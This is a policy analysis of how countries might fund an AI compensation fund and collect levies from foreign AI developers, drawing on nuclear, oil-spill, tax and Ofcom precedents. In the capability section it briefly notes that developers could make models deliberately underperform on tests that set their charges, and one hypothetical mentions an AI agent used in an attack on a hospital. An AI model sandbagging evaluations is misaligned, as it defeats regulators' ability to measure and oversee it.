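Tonnes of oil and megawatts of heat are only rough measures of risk. A refinery that hires well-maintained tankers pays the same per tonne as one that hires poorly maintained ones, and Price-Anderson charges every large reactor equally, whatever its size or condition. But outsiders can check the tonnes and megawatts. The measure used to divide the cost of an AI fund should be as easy to check and at least roughly related to the harm a developer might cause.

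Revenue is the easiest measure to check. It rises with use, so it is somewhat related to everyday harms such as bad advice, but it has very little to do with catastrophic ones. A company selling millions of harmless subscriptions would pay a great deal more than a laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers, which would pay nothing.

The number of users is a better guide to how many people a chatbot could mislead or defraud. But users are hard to count, and one malicious user could do more damage than a million ordinary ones.

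Computing power is the nearest equivalent to reactor capacity. A regulator could check the amount a developer reports against its chip purchases and electricity bills. But the comparison with reactors fails if governments have to pay according to the computers on their territory. A reactor accident starts at the reactor, whereas a model can cause harm anywhere, and the country with the data centre may have no control over the model. The charge should therefore fall on the developer that uses the computers. Computing power still does not measure the quality of safeguards, and better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing power.

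A model's capability is probably the best guide to how much harm it could do, but also the hardest to measure. Vincent (2026), who proposes using capability to set a tax on AI companies, calls measuring it accurately "very challenging". Companies would also have a reason to let their models do badly on any test that determined how much they owed.

A workable compromise would be to charge each developer in proportion to its worldwide revenue or its yearly spending on computing, whichever is larger. If four developers with a combined revenue of €150bn shared a €1bn fund with a laboratory that had no revenue but spent €5bn on computing, the laboratory would pay about €32m.

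### Dividing a €1bn fund

Suppose Country X accounts for 5 per cent of the developers' worldwide sales and 10 per cent of their users. It would owe a €1bn fund €50m if countries contributed in proportion to sales, and €100m if they contributed in proportion to users. The hypothetical developer has 40 per cent of the sales in Country X and 30 per cent of the users, so its share of the country's contribution would be €20m by sales or €30m by users.

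If the same percentages also decided how much each country could draw out, Country X would prefer to count users. But fixed shares make no sense for compensation, because they ignore where the losses occur. Suppose the fund holds €1bn and an accident causes losses of €800m in Country Y, which has 1 per cent of sales, and €50m in Country X. With shares based on sales, Country Y would get €10m and Country X €50m, while most of the money would go to countries that had no victims. If the fund pays according to losses, both countries are compensated in full and €150m is left for later accidents.

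Country X would have helped pay for an accident whose losses were mostly elsewhere, as members of any insurance scheme do, and the next losses might be in Country X. Governments accept this arrangement for oil spills, even if the largest contributors complain. It is easier to accept when companies pay the fund directly, because no government has to ask its parliament for money for foreign victims.

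Losses could also exceed the fund's €1bn. Suppose victims in the home country, which has most of the customers, claim €5bn and victims in Country Y claim €500m. If the fund pays everyone the same proportion of their claim, Country Y gets €91m. If it reserves half its money for victims outside the home country, as the nuclear convention does for damage across borders, Country Y gets the full €500m. Without such a reserve, market countries would risk paying into a fund that could be used up by claims from a single American accident.

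The home country might refuse to join. The United States is not a member of the oil funds, but they can operate without it because they charge for oil that arrives in member states. An AI fund could similarly charge only for sales to customers in its member countries. If those countries made up a quarter of the four developers' revenue, raising €1bn would take 2.7 per cent of sales there, instead of 0.7 per cent of sales worldwide. The invented developer would pay about €80m on its sales in Country X, which is bearable after a rare disaster but too much to collect every year.

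Starting with a few willing countries would probably also be quicker. Governments adopted the nuclear convention in 1997, and it took effect in 2015. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) required at least five countries with a combined 400,000 units of nuclear capacity to join before it could take effect. A treaty on spills of chemicals and other hazardous cargo dates from 2010 and will take effect in November 2027, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website. If an AI fund took 17 years to set up, the companies it was designed for might no longer exist.

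### Which harms would count?

Harm from AI can be harder to trace than an oil spill, where a fund's experts can visit the beach and see the oil. Someone who loses €20,000 to a scam that uses a convincing fake voice may not know which model produced the voice, or whether it was a frontier developer's model. If an AI compensation fund paid every such claim, it would become a general fund for crime victims, and its cost would depend little on how careful developers were.

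The fund could pay victims of the Gulfstream spill without knowing who owned the barge, because the damage clearly came from oil. Similarly, an AI fund could sensibly require good evidence that a contributing developer's model played a substantial part in the harm, without asking victims to prove whose model it was. This test would probably exclude most individual frauds. It would include, for example, an attack on a hospital's computers in which investigators found an AI agent's records.

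A shared fund would not work well for harms that are hard to price, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Faivre and Cen think these may be poor candidates for a tax, and a fund would have the same trouble deciding how much to pay for them. Courts and regulators can at least order a company to stop causing them.

### Proposed AI funds and the limits of insurance

The public funds under discussion in the United States are mostly for other purposes. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Neither this fund nor Senator Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund would give a foreign victim a right to compensation.

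In a more international proposal, Vincent assumes that very capable models owe part of their value to text, code and other data that the public created. Companies would be taxed on that part unless they could show that they used licensed data. If a system earned $10bn above its costs and half of that was presumed taxable, a company that could show that half of its data was licensed would be taxed on $2.5bn instead of $5bn. Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive but thinks that national funds, with treaties sending some of their money to shared purposes, are more realistic. Because the tax pays for the use of data, the money would go to public projects whether or not any model had caused harm.

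The researcher Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that a government insure AI developers against catastrophes, make the insurance compulsory, and set each developer's fee by surveying experts about that developer's risks. Several governments could in principle run such a scheme together, but they would have to agree on which experts to survey.

*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A company selling shares has to list what might go wrong, so the warning does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. But it suggests Country X should not count on a developer's insurance to pay for one.

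A very rich developer could pay a lot of compensation from its own money. Anthropic held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, more than the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which the Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts at over $90bn. But Anthropic needs much of that money for computing, and smaller developers have far less. A €1bn fund would not cover damage on the scale of Fukushima either. It would suit accidents that are too large for victims to bear but small enough for the industry to pay for. Governments would still have to deal with anything worse.

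### Would a fund make developers careless?

If other companies help to pay for an accident, each developer has less reason to prevent one. Critics of Price-Anderson make the related argument that by limiting what the nuclear industry has to pay, the law subsidises it and shields it from the cost of the worst accidents. India similarly argues that companies receiving less than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year may take less care over the ships they use because they pay nothing.

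A shared compensation fund could greatly weaken a developer's incentive to run safety tests. Suppose a developer can gain €400m by skipping the tests, but doing so creates a 50 per cent chance of a €1bn accident. The expected damage is €500m, so it should run the tests. But if the fund pays for the whole accident and the developer contributes 40 per cent of the fund's money, its expected cost falls to €200m, and it can expect a net gain of €200m from skipping the tests.

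One remedy is to make the developer that caused the accident pay first, as shipowners do. In this example, skipping the tests would stop being profitable only if the developer had to cover roughly the first €670m itself. A fund can also keep the right to sue the developer for whatever it has paid out, and the developer can still be fined. These measures don't help if the developer goes bankrupt, so the law should require it to hold insurance or set money aside for the part it must pay first.

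Contributions can also vary with risk, so that careful developers pay less before anything goes wrong, but such contributions can be hard to set. In the United States, *42 USC 17373* requires the companies that supply foreign nuclear plants to cover the American contribution to the nuclear convention after an accident abroad. The energy department was supposed to set a formula for dividing the cost among them by December 2010, taking account of what each company supplied, how dangerous a failure would be and how well the foreign country regulated its plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was still working on the formula in February 2025.

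Simpler formulas exist. For the smallest American reactors, the required insurance depends on the reactor's capacity and the number of people living nearby, with a minimum of $4.5m and a maximum of $74m. An AI fund could likewise start with a few facts that outsiders can check. It might take 25 per cent off the contribution of a developer that passes an independent audit, and add 25 per cent for one that reports serious incidents late.

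A shared fund should be careful about charging developers for problems they find themselves. Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. A fund that charged more for a higher percentage would give developers a reason not to look for such customers.

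## Collecting from a company with no local presence

Suppose the invented developer closes its office in Country X, keeps selling there from abroad and refuses to pay the 3 per cent levy. Country X can sue in its own courts and win a judgment for €90m. But most of the developer's money is in its home country. If that is the United States, the courts there will almost certainly not help collect a foreign tax or fine. Courts in Britain and many other countries take the same position.

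### Why foreign courts refuse

The revenue rule, under which courts refuse to collect foreign taxes, goes back to eighteenth-century English cases. According to Tax Notes (2022), the US Supreme Court explained in 2005 that judges had come to treat it as following from a similar rule that "[t]he Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

The rule applies no matter how strong the foreign country's claim is. Oregon residents who had cut timber in British Columbia owed tax there on their earnings, but in 1979 an American appeals court refused to enforce the province's judgment. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), Britain's highest court rejected a claim for unpaid Indian tax against a company in liquidation. The judges, as quoted by Canadian Accountant, assumed that courts in other countries follow the same rule. Claiming the lost tax as damages does not reliably avoid the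 rule. When foreign governments sued large tobacco companies in the United States over taxes lost to cigarette smuggling, federal courts rejected some of the suits for the same reason.

Many American states have also put the exception into statute. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2008) covers final foreign judgments for a sum of money, but excludes judgments for taxes and any "fine or other penalty". Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 13-62-103* (2008), has the same exclusions and requires the party seeking recognition to prove that the statute applies. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their head offices, excludes the same judgments.

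Governments can agree to help collect each other's tax debts. EU countries do this under a 2010 directive, as legalblog.ie's *Revenue and Penal* explains, so if Country X were a member, it could ask Ireland to collect from whatever the developer owned there. The United States has agreed to give limited help with collection in only a handful of its tax treaties.

### Fees and compensation awards

A supervision fee is harder to classify because the American statutes do not mention regulatory fees. Country X would first need a court judgment, because a regulator's invoice does not count as one. It would then have to persuade an American judge that the fee is an ordinary debt. The developer would reply that any compulsory payment to a government is a tax, and would probably win. Courts also tend to refuse to enforce another country's public law, which legalblog.ie takes to include regulatory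 rules. Country X would have a better chance of collecting a bill for specific tests that the developer had requested.

The way a regulator pursues an unpaid fee could make it harder to collect. *Lord Leong to Lord Stevenson Draft Online Safety Act SI*, a letter on the British online safety fees, explains that Ofcom can either issue a penalty notice to a company that has not paid or sue for the money. Against a company with nothing in Britain, suing for the fee alone is the better choice, because the American statutes exclude penalties.

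Compensation for victims is easier to collect through American courts than a foreign penalty. The courts presume that ordinary foreign judgments should be recognised, a rule that Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* traces to the Supreme Court's decision in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895). In 1892 the same court had defined a penal law as one that punishes an offence against the public rather than giving an injured person a remedy. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California applied similar reasoning to a French award of about €2m against an American publisher for copying photographs of Picasso's work. It held that the award was not a penalty, largely because the money went to the copyright owner.

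A hospital in Country X that won damages after an attack by an AI agent could therefore try to collect them in California. The developer could object that the foreign court had no jurisdiction over it or that the trial was unfair. If a compensation fund paid the hospital and took over its claim, the fund could reasonably argue that the claim was still private. A compulsory contribution from the developer to the same fund would look much more like a tax.

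### Clearview AI's European fines

Clearview AI is a New York company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial recognition service, mainly to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20m in 2022, and France fined it another €5.2m in 2023, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The Dutch authority added €30.5m in 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The fines total €95.7m.

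France fined Clearview a second time for ignoring its first decision, which had given the company two months to comply before it would owe €100,000 a day. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that the company sent no proof that it had complied. Clearview did not contest the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer nevertheless called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The campaign group noyb says that Clearview ignores the EU authorities and that the authorities have found no way to enforce the fines.

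Clearview contested its British fine of £7.5m. The Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British law covered the company's work, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. Two months later the tribunal allowed Clearview to take the case to the Court of Appeal, so the regulator's power to impose the fine was still in dispute more than three years after it was issued.

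European authorities have since turned to people who can't avoid them as easily. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally, according to Privacy Web, and Fortune (2024) reported that the regulator had threatened "hefty fines" for companies working with Clearview. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to jail, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Jail might be a proportionate penalty for building an illegal database of faces, but hardly for failing to pay a supervision fee.

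### 4chan and Ofcom

4chan, an American message board with no premises or staff in Britain, refused to give Ofcom a risk assessment or its worldwide revenue. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that came to £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from lawsuits. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the US Constitution or whether Ofcom could ever collect the fines in the United States. But he did observe that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties. *Ofcom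 Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats this as the end of the matter. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, but he is probably right as far as collecting the fines is concerned.

Ofcom has had little success with other companies either. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, states that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7m in total. Two providers had paid fines totalling £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that sum. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the other nine had blocked British visitors and three were still operating unchanged. Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, so a regulator that pursued an American company might have to defend itself in an American court.

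Clearview and 4chan are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would do. Clearview can copy photos of Europeans' faces without any European customers, and 4chan earns little that Ofcom could threaten. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and to have British assets that could be seized if they do not. The hypothetical developer would risk €3bn of annual sales to avoid paying €90m.

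### Why foreign sellers pay European VAT

American companies regularly pay VAT to EU governments, even though an American court would not enforce a French VAT bill. Since 2003 the EU has let digital sellers from outside the Union register for VAT in one member country without opening an office there. Every quarter the seller files a return listing its consumer sales in each country and the VAT due at that country's rate, then makes one payment. The country where it registered passes the others their shares.

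The EU opened a similar registration to its own digital sellers in 2015, and the combined system collected more than €3bn of VAT that year. It later expanded to goods and collected roughly €33bn in 2024. These totals include payments by European companies and do not measure how much tax foreign sellers failed to pay, but they show that large-scale collection can work without help from foreign courts.

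Companies have reasons to comply. Filing one return is much cheaper than filing 27. The customer normally bears the tax as part of the price, and competitors have to charge it too. A large seller usually has a subsidiary, a bank account or other business in Europe that an unpaid tax bill would put at risk. A listed company would also have to explain the debt to its auditors and investors.

If consumers account for a fifth of the invented developer's €3bn revenue in Country X and VAT is 20 per cent, the developer already has to collect €120m a year for the government. Adding the levy to the same return would take little extra work. The developer would be less willing to pay the levy than the VAT, because the levy is a charge on the company itself. The British digital services tax suggests that large companies will pay such a charge anyway, though its main taxpayers have offices and staff in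 Britain.

### Making someone in the country responsible

Country X could require the developer to appoint a local representative. The EU's AI Act already requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one before they put a model on the market. The representative keeps documents and answers the authorities, which gives them someone to bill, but the Act does not make it pay the developer's fines. The Digital Services Act does allow authorities to hold a platform's representative liable.

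Making the representative liable achieves little if it is a small law office that could not pay. Country X could ask for a bank guarantee covering a year's expected payments, in this case €90m, and draw on it if the developer did not pay. This would bind a developer that wanted to stay in the market, but a company like 4chan would not appoint a representative at all.

Business customers can deduct the charge before they pay the developer, as they do with a withholding tax. If businesses account for four-fifths of sales, they could deduct €72m of the €90m. The government would then pursue companies on its own territory, which is much easier. However, many contracts require the customer to make up any amount it deducts, so the customer may end up paying the charge. Deduction also misses purchases made through a sister company abroad.

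Cloud companies and app stores can collect from many customers at once. EU VAT law generally treats an app store as the seller of the apps it offers, so the store accounts for the tax and the authorities do not have to find thousands of developers. Country X could do the same for AI models. If 47 per cent of the developer's local sales went through distributors, which was roughly Anthropic's worldwide proportion in 2025, they would collect about €42m from a 3 per cent levy. Country X would still need another way to collect the levy on direct sales. The cloud companies are mostly American too, but they are more likely to have data centres, staff and large contracts in the country.

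### Seizing local assets

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure for collecting an unpaid fine. The regulator asks a British court to confirm that the company owes the money, and can then obtain an order that lets bailiffs seize and sell the company's British property. If the company has no British property, Ofcom may need investigators abroad to find the owners and their assets, and some companies have registered in places that reveal very little about them.

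A developer without an office in Country X may still have valuable assets there in the form of unpaid customer bills. Businesses there buy €2.4bn of its services a year, so if they pay a month after receiving the service, they owe the developer about €200m at any time. In many legal systems, a court can order a company's debtors to pay its creditor instead. Two weeks of these payments would more than cover the levy. The developer could avoid this by demanding payment in advance or signing contracts with customers' foreign affiliates, though both would inconvenience its customers.

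A local subsidiary is of limited help in collecting the levy, because its computers and bank accounts normally can't be seized for its parent's debts. A court could seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but they would be worth little to a buyer because the sales office would have no product to sell. Country X's levy law should therefore make every company in the group liable. Seizure works best as a threat, since a government that takes an American company's property may face tariffs in response.

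### Contracts, market access and blocking

Public bodies can refuse to buy from a developer that owes money. EU procurement law already requires them, in many cases, to exclude bidders with proven unpaid taxes. The effect depends on how much the government buys, and a developer that sells it nothing would be unaffected. If ministries and hospitals bought €150m of model access a year and the developer made a 20 per cent margin on it, losing those contracts would cost it €30m a year in profit. That is not enough by itself to make it pay €90m.

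Country X could instead make payment a condition of selling to anyone, as New York and Illinois will for frontier developers. Paying €90m is better for the developer than losing €3bn of sales, provided it believes the government will ban it for not paying. A ban would work only if local companies observed it, so the law would have to forbid cloud companies to resell the model of a developer that hadn't paid, and perhaps fine large customers that kept using it. Regulators might hesitate to enforce the ban if hospitals and banks depended on the model.

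Blocking is the last resort, and it collects no money. A British court can order internet providers to block a site, or order other companies to stop providing services that help it make money in Britain. Ofcom cannot get such an order for an unpaid fine alone, because the law requires a continuing breach of the safety duties. A site that blocks British visitors after a fine may therefore owe the money indefinitely without risking such an order. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could allow orders for non-payment, and orders against services that have withdrawn but could easily return.

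Blocking would affect a chatbot more than the model behind it. Internet providers can block the chatbot's website, though some users would get around the block by disguising their location with a virtual private network. Companies that reach the model through a large cloud service use the same network addresses as many unrelated businesses, so blocking those addresses could disrupt those businesses too. A court order to the cloud company would be far more precise.

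### Three developers

The same tools give very different results for the invented developer with its sales subsidiary, a developer that sells only through cloud companies, and one that publishes its model's weights for others to host.

| Tool | Local subsidiary | Resellers only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Useful | Useful for documents, less for money | Only if the developer cooperates |
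| Deduction by customers | Most business sales | Resellers can deduct | No payment to deduct from |
| Charge on resellers and app stores | Part of sales | Nearly all sales | Hosts' own sales |
| Seizure of local assets | Subsidiary and unpaid invoices | What local resellers owe it | Usually nothing |
| Public contracts | Some pressure | Some pressure, through resellers | Little |
| Payment as a condition of access | Strong | Strong, through resellers | Weak |
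| Blocking | Rarely necessary | An order to resellers works better | Existing copies remain |

The developer with the subsidiary would very probably pay the €90m, because it has employees and customers in Country X and already files tax returns there. The country needs only a clear liability for the whole group and a court that can enforce it.

Suppose a developer sells through cloud companies, and customers in Country X pay those companies €1bn a year, of which the developer receives €800m. Country X can charge the cloud companies 3 per cent of the full €1bn and collect €30m without contacting the developer. The cloud companies would want to recover €24m from the developer, which is the levy on its €800m share, and who bears that amount will depend on their contracts. The government needs to prevent the cloud companies from booking the sales through a foreign affiliate with no assets in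 the country, and could do so by making their local companies liable as well.

In the open-weight case, Country X can charge only the local companies that host the model. If they earn €50m a year from it and the law's thresholds are low enough to include them, a 3 per cent levy would raise €1.5m. A higher charge might push them towards another open model or a host abroad. Country X could require the hosts to run safety checks and to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Taxpayers or the developers that do pay fees would pay most of the cost of testing the model.

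## Overlapping charges and withdrawn products

Suppose twenty countries each charge frontier developers 0.1 per cent of worldwide revenue. Each collects €60m from the invented developer, which pays €1.2bn in total, a tenth of its profit in the good year. In the bad year it pays the same amount on top of its loss. If the twenty countries charge 0.1 per cent of local revenue instead, the total cannot exceed €60m, as long as no two countries count the same sale. Country X collects €3m of that total.

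Charges on worldwide revenue do the most damage in small markets. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each euro of sales after paying for the computing and support those sales need. If it sells €50m a year in a country, it earns €20m there, so a €60m charge would make leaving cheaper than staying. The developer would lose money under the same charge in any country where it sold less than €150m a year.

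Higher prices would also spread the cost to other countries. Every extra euro of sales adds to all twenty bills, wherever the customer is. If the developer raised its prices worldwide by about 2 per cent to recover the €1.2bn, customers in countries that charge no levy would help to pay. A levy on local revenue gives the developer a reason to raise prices only in the country that charges it.

### What if every country copied the rule?

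American courts use an "internal consistency" test to find state taxes that discriminate against interstate business. They assume that every state has adopted the same tax, then ask whether interstate business would pay more than local business.

In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explains the test with an example in which every state charges 1.25 per cent on its residents' income, wherever they earn it, and 1.25 per cent on what non-residents earn in the state. April and Bob both live in State A. April works there and pays the tax once, but Bob works in State B and pays it to both states.

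Part of Maryland's income tax worked this way, and the court struck it down by five votes to four. The majority accepted an economic analysis under which the tax was in effect a tariff, and Maryland's lawyer did not dispute the mathematics. *The Economic Foundation of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Knoll and Mason, 2017) later set out that analysis in full. The majority also saw no reason to treat taxes on revenue differently from taxes on profit, so its reasoning applies easily to AI levies.

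As an example of the test, suppose two developers each have €3bn of revenue. One sells only in Country X, and the other sells equally in twenty countries.

| Charge that all twenty countries adopt | Developer selling only in Country X | Developer selling in twenty countries | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of worldwide revenue | €3m | €60m | No |
| 0.1% of local revenue | €3m | €3m | Yes |
| Flat fee of €1m | €1m | €20m | Probably not |

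The flat fee is the least certain because the American cases differ. In the 1980s Pennsylvania charged heavy trucks $36 per axle a year. Trucks from other states drove about a fifth as far on its roads as local ones, so they paid about five times as much per mile. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Scheiner* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this tax and an earlier $25 fee for a marker that cost about $5 to issue. By then six other states had adopted flat taxes, and seven had introduced retaliatory levies.

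In a 2005 case, however, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Michigan's flat fee on trucks making deliveries within the state. It reasoned that a firm with local outlets in many places normally expects to pay local fees in each. Country X could defend a small registration fee in the same way if the fee covered paperwork its own officials had to do. It would be harder to defend a €1m fee for reading a safety report that nineteen other regulators were also reading.

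Country X can use this test when drafting a levy, although no court applies it between countries in general. To pass, the levy would have to cover domestic developers too, because if every country charged only foreign ones, a company that sold only at home would pay nothing.

A charge can pass the test and still be unreasonable, as a 50 per cent levy on local revenue would. The test also does not prevent every double charge. If India assigns a sale by where the product is used and Ireland by where it is invoiced, both rules may pass, yet the developer pays twice on one sale. The American court generally tolerates overlaps that arise only because two fair rules differ.

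### Credits and deductions

Digital services taxes and regulatory fees normally fall outside tax treaties, so any relief from a double charge has to come from the law of the developer's home country. A credit reduces the developer's home tax by the full amount of the foreign charge, while a deduction only reduces the profit on which it pays home tax. If a 2 per cent levy in Country X costs the developer €60m in a profitable year, a full credit cuts its home tax by €60m and leaves it no worse off. A deduction at a home tax rate of 21 per cent cuts its home tax by €12.6m, so it still bears €47.4m of the levy.

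ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, makes the same distinction. Credits and the exemption of foreign income can both remove double taxation entirely, but deductions remove only part of it. In the bad year, neither a credit nor a deduction helps the developer straight away, because it has no home tax to reduce.

The United States gives credits for many foreign income taxes even without a treaty, but it tightened its rules partly in response to digital services taxes. According to Alston & Bird (2021), a law firm, the Treasury argued that a tax without an appropriate connection to the country charging it "is not an income tax in the U.S. sense". The final rules, in the IRS's *Guidance Related to the Foreign Tax Credit; Clarification of Foreign-Derived Intangible Income* (2022), replaced the proposed test of that connection with a similar one, according to Grant Thornton's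 *Final FTC regs address broad range of issues*. An American developer is therefore very unlikely to get a credit for Country X's levy.

Deductions are easier to get. According to HMRC's *DST47100*, companies should be able to deduct the British digital services tax from their taxable profit in most cases, because they have to pay it in order to trade. HMRC's *DST47300* applies the same ordinary rules to other countries' digital services taxes. Ireland allows deductions for the Kenyan, Spanish and Austrian taxes if a company incurs them exclusively for its trade, according to Law360's *Ireland Makes Kenya, Spain, Austria's Digital Taxes Deductible*. A supervision fee should normally also qualify as a business expense. At a 21 per cent tax rate, a €12m fee would cost the developer about €9.5m after the deduction.

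HMRC's *DST43200* says that Britain also taxes only half the revenue from a cross-border marketplace sale when a similar foreign tax applies, and that companies claim this relief in their tax return. On €10m of commission from sales between British buyers and French sellers, the British charge falls from €200,000 to €100,000. France could still charge 3 per cent on the full €10m unless it gave a matching relief.

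The relief depends on what HMRC regards as a similar tax. HMRC's *DST43300* lists the French, Italian, Spanish and Turkish taxes as similar, but HMRC removed Malaysia's in June 2022 after a review. The UK's *Finance Act 2020* also limits the relief to marketplace transactions, so it would not help a developer if two countries charged levies on the same subscription. Country X could write a broader relief that covers any sale on which another country has already charged a similar levy.

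### Repeated audits and incident reports

Safety laws can also make a developer repeat the same work. If twenty countries each required a yearly outside audit, as Illinois will from 2028, and each audit cost €2m, the invented developer would pay €40m a year. The money would matter less than the time of the few people who understand the model. If each audit needed the same ten engineers for two weeks, they would spend forty weeks a year on audits.

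Incident reports take less work, but the engineers who have to explain an accident to twenty regulators may also be the ones trying to stop it. The American states already set different deadlines, and other countries could add their own, along with their own forms and definitions of an incident. Regulators could agree on one form, which the developer would file once by the shortest deadline. Each regulator could then ask any further questions itself.

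Under mutual recognition, each country accepts an audit that another country has already accepted. American truck registration works similarly, since a truck registered in one state can drive in the others without its owner paying another full registration fee. The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a closer equivalent, because it lets regulators in several countries use the results of one audit. If the developer had one €2m audit and paid €200,000 for local checks in each of the twenty countries, it would spend €6m instead of €40m on twenty full audits.

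The local checks would cover matters that differ between countries, such as how the model behaves in Country X's language. But one team would do most of the audit, and if that team missed a dangerous fault, all twenty countries would miss it. Developers might also look for the most lenient auditor. The countries would need a common standard and access to the full results, and preferably a rule that the regulators choose the auditor.

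A single filing can also save work within a company. According to the *Digital Services Tax Review Report*, each group files one annual return for the British tax, which avoids duplicate filings by its subsidiaries.

### Why companies withdraw products

Companies often say that a new rule will force them to withdraw a product. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 clearly led to a withdrawal. It required large platforms to bargain with news publishers if they made news available. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, which meant the duty to pay did not apply to it. Google kept news in its search results and agreed to pay C$100m a year.

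Meta could drop news and keep the rest of its business in Canada, but the hypothetical developer could not avoid a levy on all its AI sales in Country X this way, because its product is the model itself. It could more easily avoid a levy on one feature, such as advertising in AI search, by removing that feature.

Apple's delay of Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, is harder to interpret. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said in the 8 June announcement that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching the assistant on iPhones and iPads. It also complained that the Commission's reading of the law would give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame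 each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, however, says that nothing in the law prevented the launch, and that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply and only asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple described the 18 months as a gradual introduction of its solution.

Others doubt both the legal and the technical explanation. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using the delay to pressure the Commission. The German technology blog mobiFlip, in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (November 2026), suspects that the product is unfinished and notes that the test version still lacks many languages. It argues that Apple could have launched a version without some of the extras.

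Apple's plans help separate these explanations. Apple said Siri AI would be available to EU users on Macs and Vision headsets. The Commission's list of Apple products under the DMA includes the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. So Apple held the assistant back on the devices where the law required it to give rivals equal access. An unfinished product or a missing language would presumably have delayed the Mac version too. The law was therefore very probably a real reason for the delay, but that does not prove that Apple could not comply.

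Other companies have made similar choices. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) describes a growing number of delayed or missing features in the EU, and notes that Meta and Google restricted political advertising there because of an EU law. These are mostly responses to rules about how a product must work, so they are weak evidence that a 2 per cent levy would drive a developer away. When Britain and Austria introduced digital services taxes, Google stayed in both countries and added a fee to advertisers' bills.

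If the invented developer left Country X to avoid a €60m levy, it would lose sales that bring in €1.2bn a year after direct costs, so Country X could reasonably doubt a threat to leave. A threat to delay a new feature would be more credible, because a delay would cost the company much less and be easy to reverse.

A company can also avoid a charge by keeping its revenue just below the threshold. It might stop taking new customers or leave sales to a reseller. Deliberate avoidance is difficult to prove, since a company just below the threshold may simply have few customers in the country. An unusual number of companies just below the threshold would be better evidence. Country X could remove most of the incentive by charging only the revenue above the threshold, as the British digital services tax does, so that crossing it would not in itself trigger a large bill.

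### Four ways to limit the total

Charging only local revenue is the simplest remedy, because Country X can do it without waiting for anyone else. At 0.1 per cent, it would collect €3m from the hypothetical developer instead of €60m. Countries with many users but little local revenue would lose most. One with €10m of sales would collect €10,000, which would not pay for an inspector.

Countries could instead keep worldwide revenue as the base and agree on a common cap. If their combined charges were capped at 0.5 per cent of worldwide revenue, the developer would pay at most €300m, and each of the twenty countries would get €15m instead of €60m. But sharing the money in proportion to each country's claim would reward large claims. A country that doubled its rate to 0.2 per cent would get nearly €29m, and the other nineteen about €14m each.

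A cap in each country's own law limits the total less reliably, because the separate caps add up. If all twenty countries copied the EU's cap on platform fees, which is 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income, the developer could owe up to €120m in the good year and nothing in the bad year.

If the home country gave a full credit, the twenty countries could keep their €1.2bn, and the home country would lose that amount from the €2.52bn it would collect at 21 per cent in the good year. Market countries would then have a reason to raise their rates, because the developer would have less reason to object. In *Wynne*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that Maryland could have cured its tax by giving a credit, as most states do. A state that credits its residents this way gives up revenue, but it benefits when other states credit theirs. The home country of most frontier developers would benefit much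 less from other countries' credits.

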